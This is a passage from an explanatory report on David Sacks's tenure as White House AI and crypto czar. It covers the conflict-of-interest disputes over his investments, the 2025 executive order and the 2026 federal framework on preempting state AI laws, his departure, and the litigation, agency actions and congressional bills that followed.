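- Neither that office nor its officials had raised concerns about conflicts in his AI or crypto work.
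- He had sold the relevant holdings within the time his ethics agreements allowed.
- He had not influenced government purchasing or advanced the interests of particular companies, and some of the claims were "completely made up".
- The Times was wrong to suggest that he had worked for a time without an AI ethics letter.

The published article does not suggest that a letter was missing, and it dates both waivers to March. Other outlets, including TechCrunch in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (2025), had dated the AI waiver to June, probably because the White House did not post it online until 13 June. The lawyers ended by warning that going ahead with the story would show "reckless disregard for the truth". Under American libel law, a public official who sues has to prove either such disregard or deliberate falsehood. The Times replied that it remained confident in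 its reporting and that its reporters had no agenda.

On *All-In*, Sacks said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising technology investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". This is plausible, because he gave up shares in leading AI companies during a boom. But he gave no figure for the loss, and outsiders cannot calculate it without the dates and prices of the sales. The lack of those details also weakens the Times's headline.

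He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. That overstates the office's role, at least for crypto. In the passages Warren quoted, the White House wrote that it had consulted the office but made the decision itself. It also acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. Hoffman made the narrower claim that the office had determined Sacks should sell his investments in some types of AI company and could keep others.

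Many of Sacks's friends in the industry defended him on X, and he spent the day resharing their complaints, according to SFGATE's *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I am grateful we have him", in a post that SpaceDaily quotes. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, wrote that America's rivals were "studying David's every move". Both posts praised Sacks's usefulness to the country but didn't address his investments. OpenAI had spent months lobbying for the order that Sacks was promoting.

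### The critics' case

In a statement carried by Common Dreams, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign, arguing that his conflicts meant he could no longer credibly advise the White House on AI. The group said his status as a special government employee exempted him from key disclosure requirements and anti-corruption laws. The group was right that he could keep his full financial disclosure form confidential, but the main conflict-of-interest statute did apply to him, which is why he needed waivers.

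Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, criticised the waivers. She had called the arrangement "graft" after reading the crypto waiver, and in December she told NPR that both were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and were "like a presidential pardon in advance". Her complaint is that the White House gave permission too easily, not that Sacks acted without it. The Lever adds that Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed director of the Office of Government Ethics about a month before Warrington signed the crypto waiver, which makes the consultation with that office less reassuring.

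Warren had written to Sacks about his crypto interests on 6 March, and she said in May that he had not replied. That month she sent the ethics office a letter with 11 questions, including whether it had supported the waiver and whether Sacks had finished selling three holdings that he was still selling in March.

In September she and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit on his temporary post. Any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit, whether or not it is paid. In their letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), they calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House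 said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

Sacks had said in December 2024 that he would divide his time equally between the two places. Half of the 167 business days up to the date of the letter is about 84, well within the limit. Half of a full year is about 125, just under it. Both figures assume that he did almost no White House work on his California days, since even one video meeting would count as a day. No public record could show whether he had exceeded the limit, so the lawmakers asked for a list of the days he had worked.

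Steve Bannon, the best-known conservative opponent of preemption, told the Times that Sacks was a prime example of ethical conflicts in an administration where "the tech bros are out of control". A couple of weeks later, after lobbying against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago, he gave NPR a different main objection: "My bigger problem is his judgment." He thought Sacks cared only about the industry's growth and ignored the risks to the public.

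### Whether he stood to gain from preemption

None of these critics showed that Sacks broke the law by promoting preemption. They would have to prove that the December order was a particular matter, that it would directly and predictably affect a company he still had a stake in, and that his AI waiver did not cover the work, all of which would be difficult. The White House could argue that the order was broad policy because it affected everyone from chatbot makers to mortgage lenders. Critics could answer that it was aimed at AI developers, a distinct group, but the White House had written the AI waiver so that Sacks could work on AI policy while keeping these stakes.

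His financial interest in the outcome is much easier to show. Sacks argued that state AI laws were a trap for start-ups, and Craft makes its money by investing in start-ups. If he was right, removing those laws would make at least some of his portfolio more valuable.

How much Sacks stood to gain depends on the state law. California's SB 53 focuses on the largest developers, so striking it down would mainly help companies like Meta and xAI, whose shares he was selling. Colorado's act fits the critics' argument better, because a venture firm with hundreds of software companies may well own a few that sell tools for hiring, lending or insurance decisions. It was also the state law he attacked most often. But the Times named no Craft company that the act would have burdened, and Sacks's stated objections to the act don't depend on his owning one.

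The remaining argument is that someone with hundreds of AI-related investments shouldn't shape the rules for AI companies, even if lawyers allow it. This argument rests on the public's inability to see how much he stood to make, and doesn't require proof of a crime or a particular gain. The usual defence is that the government needs people who know the industry, and that such people have investments. Yet the White House could have had his knowledge without the conflict if he had left Craft and sold his remaining investments. The Times reported that Sacks agreed to join the administration only if he could keep working at his firm. He and Trump chose that arrangement, and it gave opponents of preemption a fair reason to discount his advice, even if the advice was sincere.

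### Innovation Council Action

Craft's connection with AI politics came up again after Sacks left the czar post in March 2026. That month a group called Innovation Council Action announced it would spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections, supporting candidates who favoured deregulation. Sacks championed it, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. By June, Transformer had found no sign of the money. Its article *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that one of the group's directors filed to dissolve it in April, then reversed the filing 11 minutes later.

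In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported a new company filing in Utah that listed three directors. Two were Craft executives, president Mark Woolway and chief operating officer Brian Murray. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political consultant close to Vice President JD Vance. A Craft spokesperson said that the firm was "not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity.

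Holding two of three board seats is a closer tie than a public endorsement. The group has also become more active, registering a lobbyist in late October and repeating Sacks's warnings about "regulatory capture". But the filing does not show that Sacks picked the directors or gives the group instructions. The filing became known almost a year after Trump signed the order, so it is better evidence of how Sacks's circle pursued its politics in 2026 than of why he wanted preemption in 2025.

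## The proposal to Congress, his departure and the results in 2026

The December order set no deadline for the legislative recommendation, but Sacks and Kratsios finished it in about three months. The White House published it on 20 March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its few pages of bullet points outline what a federal law should contain, without statutory wording or definitions. It still went further than the administration's earlier AI strategies. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this time the White House explicitly called on Congress to legislate.

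### What Congress was to preempt

The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". In particular, states would not be able to:

- regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon"
- unduly burden people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it
- penalise developers when a third party breaks the law using their models

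States would keep their zoning powers, including over where data centres go, and could set rules for their own use of AI in areas such as policing and public education. They could also keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI companies and users, including laws on children, fraud and consumer protection.

The framework names no state law, but its effect on the ones Sacks had attacked is fairly easy to guess. California's SB 53 requires reports from developers of the most advanced models, so it would very probably count as regulating development. Colorado's act put duties on the makers of AI tools and added steps for banks that used AI in lending, an activity that is lawful without AI. Ordinary laws against lending discrimination would survive, because they apply to every lender whatever software it uses.

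Sacks's interstate commerce argument is much stronger here than in a lawsuit against a state, because Congress has the power to pass such a law. The difficulty is the word "undue", which the White House left for Congress to define.

The framework contains few federal duties to replace the state ones, and most of them concern children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need a commercially reasonable way to check ages, such as a parent's confirmation. They would also need features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get controls over privacy, screen time and content. The White House also wanted Congress to keep new data centres from raising household electricity bills and to consider protecting people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness.

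Nothing in the framework resembles SB 53. The closest item is a recommendation that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting developers. It would not require developers to report anything. The White House also advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Supporters of SB 53 were therefore being asked to give up a state law on catastrophic risks without getting a federal one in exchange.

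### The four Cs as a legislative plan

The first five parts of the framework cover children, communities, creators, censorship and American dominance in AI. The first four match Sacks's four Cs from December, in the same order, and the fifth matches competitiveness, which he listed next. The document lists no authors, but its structure is good evidence of his influence.

The proposal puts preemption last, as part seven, after a part on education and jobs. The accompanying announcement, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), leaves it out of the six numbered objectives and presents it below them as a condition for the rest to work. This was a sensible way to promote preemption after two defeats in Congress.

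The framework's wording on child safety is narrower than the order's. Section 8 of the order required Sacks and Kratsios to leave state "child safety protections" alone. The framework instead protects "generally applicable" state laws, the limit Sacks had used in his X post, and gives as its example bans on child sexual abuse material, including material generated by AI. That phrase probably doesn't cover state laws written specifically for chatbots, which would then survive only if Congress or a court decided that their burden was not undue. Part seven mentions "particular laws to protect children", which could be read broadly to include chatbot laws, but it presents them as a kind of generally applicable law. Read strictly, the framework offered states less protection than the order required.

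The part on censorship also changed. Sacks's December post had presented the federal government as the protector against biased AI. The framework would instead bar the government from coercing AI companies to alter content for "partisan or ideological agendas" and give Americans a way to seek redress if it did. On copyright, the White House sided with the industry, saying it believed that training AI on copyrighted works is legal, but it told Congress to leave the question to the courts.

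Much less is known about how Sacks and Kratsios divided the work. According to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*, both spent the weeks before publication working with lawmakers, including the House and Senate leadership. Kratsios gave the main interview, in which he said he wanted a law "this year" and expected bipartisan support. Sacks said in a statement that Trump's order had tasked "us" with the framework, in response to a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes".

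Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a discussion draft called the "Trump America AI Act" two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it generally matched the framework's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn also proposed repealing Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

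### His departure

Sacks left the czar post six days after the framework came out. On 26 March he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee was over, as Nandita Bose reported for Reuters. He was becoming co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an outside advisory body, where he said he could make recommendations on more than AI. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) had named the council's first members the day before, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen of a16z.

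White House sources disagreed about whether Sacks had left his post as AI and crypto czar. A senior adviser to the president told Fox Business (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*) that the new role broadened his portfolio and that he "will always be" Trump's AI and crypto czar. An administration official told Mitchell (2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*) that Sacks no longer held the post and would chair the council with Kratsios. Later events support the second account, since by June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and in October Trump gave the czar title to someone else.

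The Verge's explanation for the move was that his preemption campaign had alienated Republicans. The campaign had alienated some, including Steve Bannon and several governors. Bose mentions another disagreement but doesn't link it to the move. Earlier that month, Sacks had said the United States should "declare victory and get out" of the war with Iran, and such a call was rare from a prominent administration figure.

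The 130-day limit is a plausible but incomplete explanation for Sacks's departure. If he had used up his days, he could have worked less until the earlier ones dropped out of the 12-month count. He or Trump must have preferred a different arrangement, and the public evidence doesn't show which of them wanted it or why. Becoming co-chair let him keep advising the president, but the order gave the right to be consulted to the office he had left.

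### Who took over his part

Trump did not name another AI czar for six months. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was "carrying the torch" for Sacks and for Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who was about to leave. Baasch had worked with both men to push preemption on Capitol Hill. Axios did not say he held Sacks's title.

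The vacancy mattered little for the task force, which had three other White House advisers to consult, but more for the FTC and the FCC, whose chairmen had no adviser other than Sacks to consult.

By June the administration had also shifted its attention. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Axios said the controls effectively created a licensing regime. Sacks had argued for preemption on the assumption that federal rules would be lighter than state rules.

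On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump's list of the groups Clayton would deal with, which includes consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but not state governments.

### The task force and the courts

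The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo to all staff, made the attorney general or a designee chair and the associate attorney general vice chair. The other members came from the deputy attorney general's office, the solicitor general's office and the Civil Division. The memo repeated the duty to consult Sacks's office about which laws to challenge.

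On 9 April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, the one Sacks criticised most. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the first time the department had intervened in a case against state AI regulation. Sacks welcomed the request on X, writing that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

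The department based its case on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law (Justice Department, 2026). It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. It did not use Sacks's interstate commerce argument, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint does not mention effects on other states. So in this case, the government's lawyers took up Sacks's complaint about "woke AI" but left out the patchwork of state laws, which he had presented as the main reason for the order. Leaving it out was probably good legal judgement, given the Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision.

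It is unclear whether the task force was behind the filing. The department's press release did not mention the task force, and the department did not immediately answer when Axios asked. Jenner & Block thought the intervention "could well be" a result of the order. The release quoted the head of the Civil Rights Division first. The January memo had not listed that division as a member of the task force, but it allowed the attorney general to add others.

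Colorado had repealed the targeted act by 13 July, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a note published that month by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the act "since-revised", which suggests that legislators replaced it rather than abandoning the subject. Sacks had wanted this result, but he and the Justice Department can't take all the credit, since Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the act from the start.

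In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party to the case.

That filing is in tension with Sacks's promise to protect "kids safety", since people can use these tools on pictures of children. It also counts against Riana Pfefferkorn's prediction that officials would avoid such fights, although she was mainly thinking of bans that punish individuals, and a ban on the technology applies to companies. The filing is closer to the framework's position that states should not penalise developers for what others do with their models. Sacks had left the czar post almost five months earlier,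 and no public evidence links him to the filing.

In November the Justice Department set up another AI task force, with a different job. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The missing list and the late FTC statement

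Other agencies moved more slowly. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that three tasks due on 11 March were unfinished or at least unannounced. Two months later the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

| Task in the December order | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January | Created 9 January |
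| Legislative recommendation | No date | Published 20 March |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department's notice on broadband funds | 11 March | Unpublished in late June |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Proposed version published 1 July |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline not yet running in late June |

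The missing list of states damaged the plan most, because much of the rest of the order depended on it. Even the funding threat, which Charlie Bullock had considered the order's strongest tool, had no official list to support it.

The FTC's proposal came 16 weeks late. The FTC argued that a company which distorts its AI's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims may be deceiving its customers, and that a state law requiring such distortion, such as Colorado's act, is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Moriarty (2026) noted in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the commission published the proposal hours before a holiday weekend.

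The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the commission could not preempt state laws that Congress had left in place, and that the First Amendment did not allow it to judge which AI answers were accurate enough. The second objection is similar to one the White House made in March, when it wanted Congress to stop federal officials from dictating what AI systems tell people.

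Another weakness of the theory is that it depends on the company not disclosing its aims. If a company told customers it had adjusted its model to comply with state law, it would seem not to be deceiving them, and there would be little conflict for federal law to resolve.

### Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have given Sacks part of what he wanted. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

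Like the framework, the draft barred state laws on AI development, but the framework set no end date. The draft's duties on developers were close to those of SB 53, which the framework would have removed without a replacement. That trade made a bipartisan draft possible, and the White House had not offered it in March.

By December, Congress had moved further from Sacks's position. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, although the framework had advised against a new rulemaking body. One is Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. Democrats, who almost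 unanimously opposed the executive order, take control of Congress in January 2027.

Sacks's view of state regulation changed little in 2026. His March statement on the patchwork of state laws closely resembled his December post, and on leaving office he told Bloomberg that he would keep helping to advance the framework. In April he repeated the objection to Colorado that he had made on *All-In* the previous autumn. The framework's bar on penalising developers for other people's conduct addressed the complaint about developer liability he had made on the show. But he now offered his opponents more. The moratorium he had defended in 2025 would only have stopped states from regulating AI, while the plan he helped write in 2026 left them some powers and proposed federal rules to protect children.
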